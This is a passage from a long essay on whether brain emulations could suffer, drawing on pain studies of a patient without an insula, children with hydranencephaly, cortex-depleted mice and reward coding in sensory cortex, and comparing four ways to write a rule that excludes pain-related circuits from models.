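Feinstein and colleagues tested him when he was 55. On four days they put one of his hands in circulating water at 0 °C, which most people soon find very painful. Before each test they put the same hand in water at a comfortable 33 °C. A curtain hid the tank, and nobody told him which temperature to expect. He moved a slider throughout, rating how intense the pain was in two of the cold immersions and how unpleasant in the other two. The researchers repeated the instructions every 30 seconds because his memory was poor.

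In three of the four cold immersions, Roger moved the slider to the maximum of ten, and in the fourth he took his hand out at a rating of 8.7. In the warm water, his ratings stayed at or near zero. His unpleasantness ratings tended to peak sooner than his intensity ratings, which one would not expect from someone who feels pain but doesn't mind it.

Kenneth Prkachin, an expert on facial expressions of pain, then watched silent clips of all eight immersions in random order, without knowing the temperature. He scored how far Roger lowered his brow, tightened his eyelids, wrinkled his nose and closed his eyes. Prkachin saw signs of pain 35.7% of the time in the cold clips and none in the warm ones. When Roger looked pained, his average score was 2.52 out of 16, close to the 2.45 of healthy men in a similar test. His heart rate rose in the cold water and his skin showed signs of sweating. He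 also shouted far more than volunteers usually do.

There is no special reason to distrust what Roger says about his pain, and little to support the idea that he kept the behaviour and vocabulary of pain but lost the feeling. In an interview he explained that pricking his finger for a diabetes test is painful but doesn't bother him much, because he has to do it, so he understood the difference between pain and minding it. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues had already tested his self-awareness at length, including whether he could recognise himself in a mirror and tell his own actions from other people's (*Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula*, 2012). Apart from the effects of his amnesia, they found that his self-awareness and his ability to reflect on his own mind were largely intact.

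### Did Roger feel too much pain?

Roger kept his hand in the cold water for 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 for 29 healthy men. Based on this, his high pain ratings and his shouting, Feinstein and colleagues suggest that his pain was sometimes excessive. In their view, the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala may help to regulate pain more than they produce it, so Roger has lost some of his ability to reduce pain. This would also fit the two cingulotomy patients who rated painful heat as worse after surgery.

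The evidence that Roger's pain was excessive is weaker than the evidence that he felt pain at all. His average time was less than one standard deviation (107 seconds) below the healthy men's, and 41% of them had given up by 151 seconds, the longest he lasted. They were also much younger, averaging 29 years old. The virus had also damaged Roger's medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that people need to control themselves around others. He may have shouted and pulled his hand out because he was less restrained than the other men, even if the water hurt him no more than it hurt them.

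Roger gave up sooner on each successive day, after 151, 107, 54 and 37 seconds, although his amnesia should have prevented him from remembering much about the earlier sessions. Four different times in random order would decrease steadily like this one time in 24, so it could easily be chance. If it isn't, he may have learned something from the cold that he could not consciously recall, and learned it without an amygdala.

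### A man with no insula

Some of Roger's left insula survived, and the remaining tissue might have produced his pain. Feinstein and colleagues think this very unlikely, partly because their scans suggested that the tissue was disconnected from the rest of his brain. They also mention another patient who reportedly still felt pain even though his or her insula was completely gone on both sides.

Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013), in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, studied this man, who had the same kind of infection as Roger, to test Craig's view that human feelings depend on the insula. They found all aspects of his feeling intact. However, Feinstein and colleagues call the reports of his pain anecdotal, so his case is weaker evidence about pain than Roger's.

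He had a sense of himself. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits*, by the neuropsychologist Mark Solms and the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, includes part of an interview with him. When the interviewer asked what he would think if his mind belonged to somebody else, he asked when the brain transplant had taken place.

Damasio and colleagues conclude that feelings first arise below the cortex, in groups of brainstem cells that receive signals from the whole body. The cortex then repeats these signals and connects them to decisions and imagination. In *The nature of feelings*, Damasio and Carvalho (2013) add that a map of the body's state is not enough for a feeling. A feeling also depends on other conditions, probably including how intense the bodily change is and how awake the animal is. If they are right, a simulated brainstem could contain such a map and still feel nothing.

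### What a few patients can prove

Two patients would be far too few to estimate how often brain damage makes pain less unpleasant. But the claim that nobody can suffer without certain regions is universal, so one genuine exception refutes it. The small numbers therefore matter less than whether Roger is a genuine exception. (Small numbers are normal in this field. Even pain asymbolia has only about 30 reported cases, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*.)

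The exclusion rule would remove more than Roger lost. Besides the island of insula, he kept a strip of cortex just above the left anterior cingulate that often responds to pain in scans. He also kept the back of the cingulate, which the rule excludes, and the nociceptive pathways, without which the ice water would probably not have hurt him. His case therefore tests only three items on the list, and only for pain. It is still a serious problem for the rule, because those three items are supposed to account for the unpleasantness of pain once the signal has arrived.

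The age of the damage is harder to account for. Roger had lived with it for about 27 years, and other regions may have taken over the work of the lost ones. Feinstein and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that if other regions could take over, the lost ones were never necessary. They contrast pain with conscious vision, which other regions cannot restore after a person loses the early visual cortex.

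Their reply works less well for a model than for a living brain, because a model with fixed connections cannot reorganise. If engineers copied a healthy adult brain and deleted the three regions Roger lost, the copy would be more like Roger in the first days after the virus struck than like Roger when he was later tested in the laboratory. Ice water might have felt different to him in those first days. A model that keeps learning could eventually become more like the later Roger, so engineers who tested it only on the day they finished it could miss the change.

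None of this shows that a model of sensory cortex alone could suffer. Roger's case shows that the regions he kept are enough for suffering, at least in a living body. The permitted regions, nearly all of which he also kept, are a much smaller set and may not be enough on their own. Roger had a brainstem, a hypothalamus, a thalamus and a hand in ice water, and an isolated model of the somatosensory cortex has none of these.

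Roger's case matters more if people read the exclusion rule as allowing researchers to model everything except the barred circuits. Researchers could then build most of a brain, which can apparently suffer even without those circuits. If the rule allows them to model only sensory and motor regions, his case gives little reason to worry that the model would suffer.

### Circuits missing from the list

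Some surviving part of Roger's brain must have made the ice water unpleasant. Feinstein and colleagues tried to find it by scanning his brain while he was in pain, but he moved too much for usable scans. They suggest several candidates, including the somatosensory cortex, the brainstem and the thalamus. Philippi and colleagues found that the virus had also largely spared the hypothalamus, a structure beneath the thalamus that controls hunger, thirst, body temperature and many hormones.

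The periaqueductal grey, the midbrain region that makes a frightened animal freeze, is an obvious omission from the rule. It also helps to produce flight and cries of distress, so a modeller interested in movement could describe it as a motor region. Neuroscience News' *Brain Circuit That “Invents” Chronic Pain Identified* reports that stimulating its pathway through the lower brainstem reduces pain. When researchers stimulated a different circuit several times in healthy mice, the animals became oversensitive to pain for weeks. Adding the periaqueductal grey to the list might therefore remove both a source of fear and a source of pain relief.

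The rule does cover part of the parabrachial nucleus, because one of the routes for injury signals ends there. But recent work suggests that the nucleus does more than relay these signals. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Nicholas Betley of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues observed the parabrachial neurons that carry the Y1 receptor, which responds to the chemical messenger neuropeptide Y, in animals with brief and lasting pain. Penn Today reports that the neurons responded to brief pain but also kept firing steadily during lasting pain.

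Hunger, thirst and fear can make these neurons less active. An earlier version of the study, *A parabrachial hub for the prioritization of survival behavior*, attributes the effect to neuropeptide Y from several sources. This makes sense for a starving animal, which needs to look for food even if its paw hurts.

A rule that relies on blocking injury signals may not stop the steady firing, which can continue when nothing painful is happening to the animal. If engineers copied the brain of a mouse in lasting pain and then deleted the pathways from its spinal cord, the copied parabrachial neurons might go on firing, provided the deletion spared them. Removing the amygdala would not isolate these neurons either, because the parabrachial nucleus also connects directly to the reward system of the midbrain, according to *Pain Perception and Modulation*. It is unclear whether the firing feels bad,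 since mice can't tell us and the nucleus may only send warning signals to circuits elsewhere that produce the feeling.

Other parabrachial cells also seem to contribute to lasting pain. *Parabrachial Calca neurons drive nociplasticity* (Condon, 2024) examines one group, which appears to drive pain that outlasts an injury or arises without one. *Parabrachial bombesin receptor subtype 3 neurons facilitate heat hypersensitivity in persistent pain* describes another, which makes animals in lasting pain more sensitive to heat.

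The evidence from people is only correlational. According to *A review of descending pain modulation in humans*, people whose parabrachial activity is more closely coupled with activity in the periaqueductal grey and other parts of the brainstem tend to rate acute pain as worse. This coupling appears during and after a painful stimulus but not while people wait for the stimulus, so it probably contributes little to dread.

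The hypothalamus can apparently make an animal feel bad without any injury. In 2015 Betley and colleagues switched on the hypothalamic neurons that normally become active when a mouse is hungry. The mice learned to avoid flavours and places paired with this activity. In the same year Prabhat Kunwar and colleagues activated a different group of hypothalamic cells, which made mice freeze or try to escape. The mice avoided the place where the cells had been activated, and their defensive state outlasted the stimulation. An emulation that followed the exclusion rule could contain both groups of cells.

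The thalamus is harder to exclude because nearly all pain signals pass through it, as do the signals that the visual and somatosensory cortex need. Banning all of it would cripple the sensory models that the rule is meant to allow. A narrower ban could cover the nuclei near its midline, some of which connect to the cingulate, and allow those that mainly relay sight or touch.

### Panksepp's electrodes

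Panksepp spent much of his career arguing that the basic emotions come from these deeper structures. He and his colleagues implanted electrodes in the brains of rats, guinea pigs and chicks, passed small currents through them and recorded what the animals did. From this work and earlier experiments on other species, he concluded that mammals share seven emotional systems, which he named seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic (the distress of separation) and play. All of them depend heavily on regions below the cortex.

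He observed how the animals behaved during stimulation and also tested whether they would work to turn the current on or off. In a 1971 study, stimulating some sites in a rat's hypothalamus produced a furious attack, while stimulating others produced a quiet, predatory one. Rats tried to escape the current that made them furious but would switch on the current that made them hunt. Both currents caused biting, so the difference seems to be whether the rats liked the state they were in.

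In 1969 the neurosurgeon Blaine Nashold and his colleagues reported that patients felt intense fear when an electric current passed through or near the periaqueductal grey. These reports matter more than rats' behaviour because the patients could say how the stimulation felt.

But the rats and the patients still had a cortex. The current could have started activity in the midbrain that caused a feeling only when it reached the insula or another higher region. Electrodes also excite fibres that pass through the target, so the effect may have begun somewhere else. LeDoux, who doubts that the amygdala generates conscious fear, also thinks that these deeper circuits control defensive behaviour and that conscious fear depends on the cortex. A rat could in principle learn to switch off a current without feeling anything, since even simple programs can learn from a negative signal.

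Experiments that remove the cortex partly answer this objection. In 1928 Philip Bard reported that cats without a cortex still hissed, arched their backs and lashed out, as long as the back of the hypothalamus remained. His contemporaries called this "sham rage" because they assumed the cats felt nothing. In 1994 Panksepp and colleagues removed the cortex of rats soon after birth and found that they still played together as juveniles, although they pinned each other less often. These experiments rule out the cortex as the source of the behaviour, but they don't show that the animals felt anything.

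### Children born with almost no cortex

Some children are born with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres. It often happens because the brain loses part of its blood supply before birth. The brainstem and some of the thalamus usually survive. Doctors have often described these children as being in a vegetative state.

The neuroscientist Björn Merker disagreed in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007). He had spent a week with five families whose children, aged ten months to five years, had the condition. The children were awake and often alert. They smiled and laughed when pleased, and fussed, arched their backs and cried when displeased. They had favourite toys and tunes and responded differently to familiar people and strangers. When a parent played with a child, the child's smiles could build to giggles and then great excitement.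 Merker concluded that the upper brainstem can support a basic kind of conscious feeling without the cortex.

If Merker is right, a model could lack every cortical region on the list and still be capable of distress. But his observations were informal, and parents who have learned to read a child's smallest movements may sometimes read too much into them. Laughing and crying can also occur without the matching feeling. Some adults with brain damage burst into tears when they are not sad, and describe the crying as involuntary.

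Another objection is that children with hydranencephaly often keep some cortex, usually at the back of the head, and this remnant might support their feelings. Merker replied that many of them hear better than they see, even though the surviving tissue is more likely to be visual cortex than auditory cortex. The remnant is therefore less likely to account for everything the children do, but it could still contribute to what they feel.

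The children's brainstems also developed without a cortex, and may have adapted to do things that an ordinary adult's brainstem does not. So even if the children feel pleasure and distress, we cannot infer that the brainstem produces these feelings in everyone else, or that a brainstem copied from an adult and run alone would have them.

### Mice grown without most of their cortex

In September 2026, Pașca's laboratory described mice that develop only 2% of their cerebral cortex and lack most of the hippocampus, according to Live Science's *Scientists shrank mice's brains and replaced the missing tissue with human 'organoids'*. The researchers used genetic engineering to remove the tissue and make room for human organoids. They compared mice with human grafts, mice with the space left empty, and ordinary mice.

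Pașca said in WYSO's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) that nobody looking at the mice without grafts would guess that half their brain volume was missing. These mice moved well but did worse on memory tasks. Simon Schäfer of the Technical University of Munich points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice* that the structures below the cortex were still there.

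Because these mice never had the missing tissue, they resemble a model built without a cortex more than they resemble Roger. They also provide clearer evidence than children with hydranencephaly, because the researchers could control what was missing and study many animals in the same way. They are less useful for understanding people. Isaac Chen, a neurosurgeon at the University of Pennsylvania, told Live Science that the cortex makes up much less of a mouse's brain than of ours, and that mice seem able to manage without it.

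The researchers tested how the animals responded to heat and touch. Lavazza (2026), in *When sentience becomes a moving target*, notes that all three groups pulled away in much the same way, but adds that this does not settle whether the pain felt the same to them. The spinal cord can pull a paw away without the brain, and Corder's mice still pulled their paws away when pain seemed to bother them less. A more informative test would be whether mice without a cortex learn to avoid a place where something hurt them, or keep tending a sore paw.

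The mice with human grafts spent less time in the middle of a dark chamber than either of the other groups, and they stood on their hind legs less often than ordinary mice. Researchers usually treat both behaviors as possible signs of anxiety. Poorer coordination could also explain them, and neither shows that the mice felt distressed. But if the grafts did make the mice more anxious, immature cortical tissue had that effect without forming an insula, a cingulate or any other distinct region.

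## Valence signals in sensory and motor regions, and where a rule could draw its line

Signals related to reward, punishment and emotion appear in nearly all sensory and motor regions, in mice, monkeys and people, even though the exclusion rule permits models of these regions because it assumes they have little to do with valence. Much of this activity probably comes from things that accompany a reward, such as licking, rather than from the reward feeling good.

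### Reward signals across the mouse brain

*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 139 mice. The data come from the International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that train mice on the same task and pool their recordings. In the task, a pattern appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a small wheel with its front paws to bring it to the centre. If it succeeds it gets water, and if not it hears a burst of noise and must wait two seconds. The researchers inserted 699 probes across 279 brain areas and recorded 621,733 units, each of which is a neuron or a few neurons that the probe could not tell apart. Their main analyses used 62,857 well-separated neurons from 201 regions.

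They then tried decoding, which uses a simple statistical model to infer what happened from one region's activity. From activity in the 200 milliseconds after the outcome, they could tell correct from incorrect trials in nearly every region, and almost perfectly in many. They could decode wheel speed in 163 of the 201 regions. Signals for the pattern's position were much less widespread. Only 0.5% of neurons responded to it once the researchers held other variables constant, compared with 4% for the direction the mouse was about to choose.

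Auditory, somatosensory and motor cortex, all of which the exclusion rule permits, were among the regions sensitive to reward. But mice lick when water arrives, and many regions oscillated together at about ten cycles a second during reward, closely matching the licking. Meshulam and colleagues therefore think that movement explains more of the activity than reward in any abstract sense. The mice also hear a valve click before the water and a noise after a mistake, which would account for the early response in auditory areas.

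The effect on a typical neuron was small. When the researchers dropped the term for a correct outcome from their model of each neuron's firing, the share of variance the model explained fell by 0.0086 on average, or less than one percentage point. Dropping any other term reduced it by even less.

Meshulam and colleagues suggest two ways to separate pleasure from licking. Researchers could stimulate the dopamine system directly, so that the mouse has nothing to lick, or give water to a mouse that has already drunk its fill. The sated mouse would make the same movements but presumably enjoy the water less.

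### Reward in visual and motor cortex

Souza, Vieira and colleagues (2026), in *Reward coding across mouse visual cortical areas*, looked for reward signals in six visual areas. They used existing recordings from 54 mice that had learned to lick for water when a picture on a screen changed. Of 54,039 units, they classed 11,032, or about 20%, as responding specifically to reward. Most of these units fired less around the time of the reward, but the proportion that did so fell from 86% in the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, to 51% in the area at the top of the visual hierarchy.

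The median unit in this group fired about 23% less in the two seconds after reward than in the half-second before it. But many of these neurons become more active as the animal anticipates the water, so part of the drop is the end of that build-up. The drop is only about 7% when compared with activity between 1 and 1.5 seconds before the reward.

A unit counted as specific to reward if it responded differently when the mouse earned water than when it missed a change or saw the same pictures replayed with no task. Neither comparison can separate the effect of the water from that of the licking, because a miss is by definition a trial without a lick, and the mice did not lick during the replay either.

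The motor system provides better evidence for a reward signal separate from movement. Ramkumar, Dekleva and colleagues (2016), in *Premotor and Motor Cortices Encode Reward*, trained two monkeys to reach for hidden targets and gave them juice when they succeeded. About 28% of neurons in the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, and 12% in the primary motor cortex changed their firing depending on whether juice was coming. Most of these neurons fired more when it was not. Drinking cannot explain this, since the monkeys got no juice on those trials, and one monkey that the researchers filmed sat still during them.

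In a further test on one monkey, Ramkumar and colleagues withheld the juice after some successful reaches. The neurons still fired more, so they were responding to the missing juice rather than to failure. The effect appeared across the premotor population in all nine recording sessions but across the primary motor population in only two. The researchers could not rule out that the monkeys were mentally rehearsing the movement after a disappointment.

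Tracking success helps a motor system repeat the movements that work. *Cell-type-specific responses to associative learning in the primary motor cortex* describes earlier work in which some motor neurons in mice responded only to successful reaches and others only to failed ones. Visual cortex can also learn about outcomes, as when its neurons come to track the delay between a flash of light and the water that follows. In *Visual Cues Predictive of Behaviorally Neutral Outcomes*, Monk, Allard and Hussain Shuler (2021) found that aversive training suppressed such lasting activity.

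### Emotion in human visual cortex

Kragel, Reddan and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion schemas are embedded in the human visual system*, trained an artificial neural network to sort pictures by the emotion they evoke. According to an earlier version of the paper, the network distinguished 11 categories, and the researchers checked it on more than 25,000 images and films. In two brain-scanning studies, they decoded several categories of emotion from activity in people's visual cortex. Kragel told the University of Colorado Boulder that the visual cortex itself plays an important role in emotion, which many people attribute to older parts of the brain.

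The visual cortex could carry information about valence without producing any feeling, because frightening things look different from pleasant ones. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* reports that units selective for emotional pictures appear even in networks trained only to recognise objects. A network that can distinguish snakes from desserts already has most of the information it needs to predict how people will react to each.

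Another possibility is that the amygdala sends signals back to the visual cortex. In *Layer-specific, retinotopically-diffuse modulation in human visual cortex*, the expression on a face changed activity throughout people's primary visual cortex, including the parts that represent places beyond the edge of the display. The face's appearance can't easily explain a response there, but diffuse feedback from the amygdala could.

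A model fitted to recordings of visual cortex will reproduce some of the amygdala's influence even though it contains no amygdala, which complicates the exclusion rule. However, the model would copy only the effects of that influence on vision, not the circuit that produced them.

There are similar findings for other permitted regions. *Neocortical substrates of feelings evoked with music* reports that researchers could decode feelings evoked by joyful and frightening music from the somatosensory cortex and a visual area that processes motion, as well as from the cingulate and the insula. The paper suggests that the visual result came from mental imagery, since listeners in an earlier study had pictured monsters during frightening music and people dancing during joyful music.

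### An unpleasant puff of air

Kauvar, Richman and colleagues (2025), in *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, puffed air at the eyes of mice and people to study how long a feeling lasts and whether anything can stop it. Decoding a picture's emotional category reveals little about either. Each puff caused a quick blink, then a slower and more variable partial closing of the eye. People called the puffs unpleasant. Under ketamine, a drug that can make people feel detached from their experiences, they still blinked and knew the puffs were happening, but they closed their eyes less afterwards and mostly stopped describing the puffs as aversive.

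The researchers recorded from electrodes that surgeons had already implanted in people with epilepsy. Sixteen patients received the puffs, and the main analysis included seven. To be included, a patient had to show a significant reduction in the slower eye closure under ketamine and then some recovery. Selecting patients this way makes sense when looking for the brain activity behind the effect, but the seven therefore can't be used to estimate how common the effect is.

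In both people and mice, a signal spread quickly through most of the recorded brain, followed by a longer-lasting pattern of activity. Ketamine largely preserved the quick signal but shortened the later activity. In people, the changes under ketamine were statistically significant in three brain networks, one of which consists of somatosensory and motor cortex. In mice, the later activity built up over a series of eight puffs and took tens of seconds to fade.

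A simplified version of the researchers' model explains the build-up. Suppose each puff adds an amount $s$ to the activity, which then decays with a time constant $\tau$. If the puffs are $T$ seconds apart, the activity just after puff number $n$ is

$$x_n = s\left(1 + e^{-T/\tau} + \dots + e^{-(n-1)T/\tau}\right) = s\,\frac{1-e^{-nT/\tau}}{1-e^{-T/\tau}}$$

If $\tau$ is three times $T$, the activity after eight puffs is about 3.3 times as high as after one. If $\tau$ is half of $T$, it is only 1.2 times as high, because each response has mostly decayed before the next puff arrives. Kauvar and colleagues reproduced ketamine's effect by shortening the decay time alone.

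The same equation describes a leaking bucket refilled at intervals, so persistence alone can't be a sign of suffering. Ketamine also shortened the mice's response to a harmless tone, although that response was briefer to begin with. The activity ketamine shortens is therefore not specific to unpleasant events.

The lasting response may also depend on connections between regions. The sites with the most persistent activity were less closely coupled under ketamine, which suggests they normally keep one another active. If so, a model of somatosensory cortex alone might not reproduce the lasting response. The researchers had few recordings from the amygdala but say it may also take part.

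### From a signal to a feeling

Decoding, like brain scans of people in pain, shows only a correlation. A region whose activity reveals a reward might be storing the result to improve the next movement rather than making the reward feel good.

Stimulation and damage are better tests, and their results for the visual cortex are fairly reassuring. Electrically stimulating it typically makes people see flashes of light rather than feel distress, and people blinded by damage to it can still be happy or miserable. The secondary somatosensory cortex is the main exception among the permitted regions, since stimulating it sometimes causes pain.

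Sensory and motor regions contain plenty of information about good and bad outcomes, but little evidence suggests that most of them produce the accompanying feelings. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the exclusion rule seems to need. Whether a circuit that uses such information could feel something on its own is a separate dispute.

### A model of the mouse visual cortex

The digital twin of the mouse visual cortex mentioned earlier is an example of a permitted model. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes its four connected parts.

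One part uses a camera image of the mouse's eye to work out how each frame of a film falls on the retina. Another takes the mouse's running speed, the width of its pupil and how fast the pupil is changing, and condenses them into eight numbers that it updates continuously. These measurements track arousal, meaning how alert or excited the animal is. A much larger network, the core, combines the eight numbers with the film to compute visual features. The last part predicts the firing of neuron $n$ from the features at one location in the image:

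$$r_n(t) = \exp\left(\mathbf{w}_n\cdot\mathbf{h}_n(t) + b_n\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_n(t)$ is a list of 512 features, $\mathbf{w}_n$ gives each feature's weight for this neuron, and $b_n$ sets the neuron's baseline activity. The predicted neurons all get their input from the core and do not connect to one another. The core is an ordinary artificial neural network whose wiring does not particularly resemble that of a mouse brain.

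Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice, then kept it fixed and fitted the rest of the model to new animals. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, adjusted for noise so that a perfect model would score 1. With this core, less than 30 minutes of recording from a new mouse was enough for a median score above 0.65, while models trained from scratch needed more than an hour. For the mouse that supplied the cubic-millimetre wiring map described earlier, median scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.76.

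A cautious regulator might ask the laboratory to remove the arousal inputs, since arousal is part of most strong emotions. When Wang and colleagues removed the part of their model that processes running and pupil size, accuracy fell by 2.8%. Many laboratories could accept that loss, but the removal would stop them from using the model to study how alertness changes vision.

But removing these inputs would do very little to prevent suffering. A mouse's pupils widen when it is frightened, but also when it is excited or running, so their size does not show whether the animal feels good or bad. The model receives a number from outside rather than generating arousal itself, and it uses that number to adjust its predictions. A researcher could hold the number constant or change it. Removing the input would also leave the effects of arousal in the training data, because the animals' alertness kept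 changing while their neurons were recorded.

Wang and colleagues' model of the visual cortex would be a little more worrying if it included the effects of reward or fear. It had little chance to learn these effects because they recorded mice that were passively watching films. Someone could train the same kind of network on recordings from mice that were working for water or expecting a shock, and it would still be a model of the visual cortex.

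### Four ways to write the exclusion rule

A rule could define what it bars by anatomical region, by pathway or cell type, by what a circuit does, or by the data and rewards used to train the model. The table applies each version to three models: the mouse visual cortex model just described, a region-level model of a person's whole brain, and a simulation like Shiu's, with fixed connections, but built on one of the newer maps that cover both the fly's brain and its nerve cord.

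| What the rule goes by | Mouse visual cortex | Human whole-brain model | Whole-fly simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas region | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |
| Pathway or cell type | Allowed | Barred by a list of pathways; a list of cell types does not apply | Barred |
| Measured function | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed while its connections are fixed |
| Training data or reward | Allowed | Depends on the scans | Allowed |

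The exclusion rule as usually stated combines three atlas regions (the insula, the cingulate and the amygdala) with the nociceptive pathways, which are defined by what they carry. The first row of the table covers only the three regions.

### Atlas regions

A rule based on a list of regions would be the easiest to follow, because neuroscientists already label their data by region. Meshulam and colleagues, for example, assigned every recorded neuron to a region in a standard atlas of the mouse brain. Compliance is harder to check from outside. When Wang and colleagues used a model's fitted weights to predict which of four visual areas each neuron came from, their accuracy was 68%, compared with 25% for guessing, so an inspector would need the laboratory's records.

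A list of barred regions would also draw the line in odd places. The taste cortex is sensory, but it lies partly in the insula. In *Neuronal Sequences and dynamic coding of water-sucrose categorization in rat gustatory cortices*, 210 of 388 neurons in the front of the rat insula distinguished correct, rewarded choices from wrong ones. In the orbitofrontal cortex, 231 of 422 did so, nearly the same proportion. The list would bar a model of the insular area but not cover the orbitofrontal cortex.

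### Pathways and cell types

A rule that lists pathways or cell types could follow the evidence more closely. It could exclude the cingulate neurons that carry opioid receptors, or the amygdala neurons that Corder's team silenced, without excluding neighbouring neurons. The mouse visual cortex model would be allowed because it contains neither group.

Human whole-brain models represent connections between regions but not cell types, so a rule could require the modeller to delete specific connections, such as the one between the amygdala and the insula. The modeller would first need to know which connections matter. *A human colliculus-pulvinar-amygdala pathway encodes negative emotion* (Kragel, Čeko and colleagues, 2021) describes a route to the amygdala that responds to unpleasant images and sounds but not to painful stimuli. A list of only pain pathways would omit this route, and adding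 it would extend the ban to the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that receives signals directly from the eyes.

The fly simulation fails this version of the rule. Flies have neurons that detect injury and dopamine neurons that signal punishment, and the wiring maps are detailed enough to identify many of them. But a simulation in the style of Shiu's gives every neuron the same electrical properties and leaves out the slow chemical effects of dopamine. The rule would bar the simulation because some of its cells are named after neurons on the list, even though they lack the functions that put the real neurons there.

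### Measured function

A rule could bar any model with a state that works like suffering, rather than list the brain parts to exclude. Which models it barred would depend almost entirely on the test for that state. If the test were only whether good and bad outcomes can be decoded from the model, the rule could bar nearly every detailed model of a mammal's brain, including models of visual cortex.

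A stricter test would look for a lasting state that many kinds of harm can set off and that changes several unrelated behaviours. Researchers would then switch the state off and check that its effects disappeared. The air-puff experiment comes close to the first part of this test, since a series of puffs also made the mice seek rewards less for a while.

The mouse visual cortex model would pass because it has no behaviour for such a state to change. Most human whole-brain models would also pass, even though they include all three barred regions, because they produce only waves of activity. The fly model is a less clear case. A fly simulation with fixed connections cannot learn to avoid anything, but one that could learn and had a body to protect might fail.

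Unlike the others, this version requires researchers to build a model and expose it to simulated harm in order to test it, and by then any suffering may already have happened. They could reduce the risk by testing the real tissue first. If they can silence a region in a mouse without changing how the animal reacts to pain or reward, a model of that region is probably safe to build.

### Training data and rewards

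The last version of the rule depends on how the model was built. It might bar recordings from animals that were in pain, afraid or working for a reward. The mouse visual cortex model would pass, but the same network trained on recordings from the mice in Souza's study would fail because those mice were earning water. A human whole-brain model would pass if its builders fitted it to scans of people at rest and fail if they used scans of people in pain, even if the equations were identical.

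A rule could instead bar data from certain regions, but a model might be able to infer the missing activity. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* describes a model that infers activity in brain areas that nobody recorded in a particular animal. The researchers used data from 20 of the International Brain Laboratory's mice, covering eight brain areas, and tested the predictions by hiding one recorded area in each session. None of the eight was on the exclusion rule's list. Still, leaving one mouse's amygdala out of a dataset might achieve little if the dataset included recordings from other mice's amygdalae.

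The rule might also forbid training a model with rewards and punishments. That would affect a virtual fly whose walking controller was penalized for falling over during training, but not a simulation built directly from a wiring map. Punishment would need a careful definition, because Wang and colleagues trained their model by reducing a measure of its prediction errors. If that counts as punishment, the rule would bar almost every trained network.

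### Flies, mice and people

A fly has no insula, cingulate or amygdala. The last common ancestor of flies and mammals, which lived more than 500 million years ago, had none of them, so nothing in a fly's brain corresponds to them by descent. A rule that excludes only these three regions would therefore allow any simulation of a fly, however complete.

Someone could extend the list to flies by adding structures that do the same job as the regions already on it. The mushroom bodies, a pair of brain structures in which flies learn which smells lead to reward or punishment, are an obvious choice. But biologists have also compared them with the hippocampus, because they are important for memory, and with the cerebellum, because their wiring is similar. Comparing them with the amygdala depends on first deciding which function matters, so the extended list would select structures by function even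 though it named them by anatomy.

Matching brain regions across species is also a problem among mammals, though a smaller one. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the mouse anterior cingulate corresponds to the human one, and most of the detailed evidence about its cells comes from mice. Kauvar and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty by comparing how activity changed over time in each species instead of matching every region. This was possible because mice and people both close their eyes after a puff of air. Flies have no eyelids, so extending the comparison to them would require measuring a different behaviour.

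A literal reading of the list of regions would bar even the crudest human whole-brain model but allow a simulation of an entire fly. Neither is likely to suffer, and there is no obvious reason to worry more about the crude human model than about the fly simulation.

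## Whether suffering depends on a circuit or on what the circuit computes

Suffering might require living cells, a particular kind of brain structure, or just the right sort of processing in any material. Which of these is true affects whether a whole-fly simulation should worry anyone more than a crude model of a human brain. The exclusion rule makes most sense if suffering requires a particular structure, but even then it has to exclude that structure.

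### Only living things suffer

On biological views, a computer model cannot suffer, whichever brain regions it includes, because only living tissue can. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that we have no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything than to expect a simulated rainstorm to make us wet. The usual reply is that some simulations are real examples of what they simulate, as when a program that simulates someone doing sums really does sums. The dispute is therefore partly about whether simulating suffering would produce real suffering, as simulating arithmetic produces real arithmetic, or would only represent it, as a simulated rainstorm represents rain.

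Neurons do a lot that the connectome equation leaves out, including neuromodulation. Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, point out that one neuron can release different mixtures of chemicals depending on how strongly it fires. Nervous systems also evolved inside bodies that already had to feed, repair and reproduce themselves. Someone with a biological view can argue that suffering is part of this work of staying alive, which no program does. Sinmez and colleagues argue only that clever performance is not enough to establish feeling.

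Benitez and colleagues list the differences between computers and brains that sceptics about machine consciousness usually mention. Computers have no body, no central "I" and no evolutionary history. They are also made of different materials, keep memory apart from processing and work digitally. Benitez and colleagues reply that robots have bodies, that engineers could design a machine as if it had evolved, and that neuromorphic chips already work more like brains. These are good replies to complaints about today's computers, but they don't answer the view that life itself matters, since a neuromorphic chip isn't alive either.

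An old thought experiment is a harder problem for that view. In it, surgeons replace the neurons of a woman with toothache, one at a time, with devices that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour never changes, so she keeps complaining about the tooth. If only living tissue can suffer, her pain must have faded or stopped at some point without her mentioning it. Benitez and colleagues report the standard answer, that chips differ so much from neurons that surgeons could not faithfully replace even one. That may be true of any chip engineers know how to build, but it leaves open what would happen with a better device.

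If a biological view is right, the exclusion rule would hold back work on computer models without protecting anyone, though it could still matter for assembloids, which are alive. Someone who thinks a biological view is probably right, but isn't sure, might want the rule as a precaution. That makes sense only if the rule would prevent suffering if another view is right.

### Brian Key's case against fish pain

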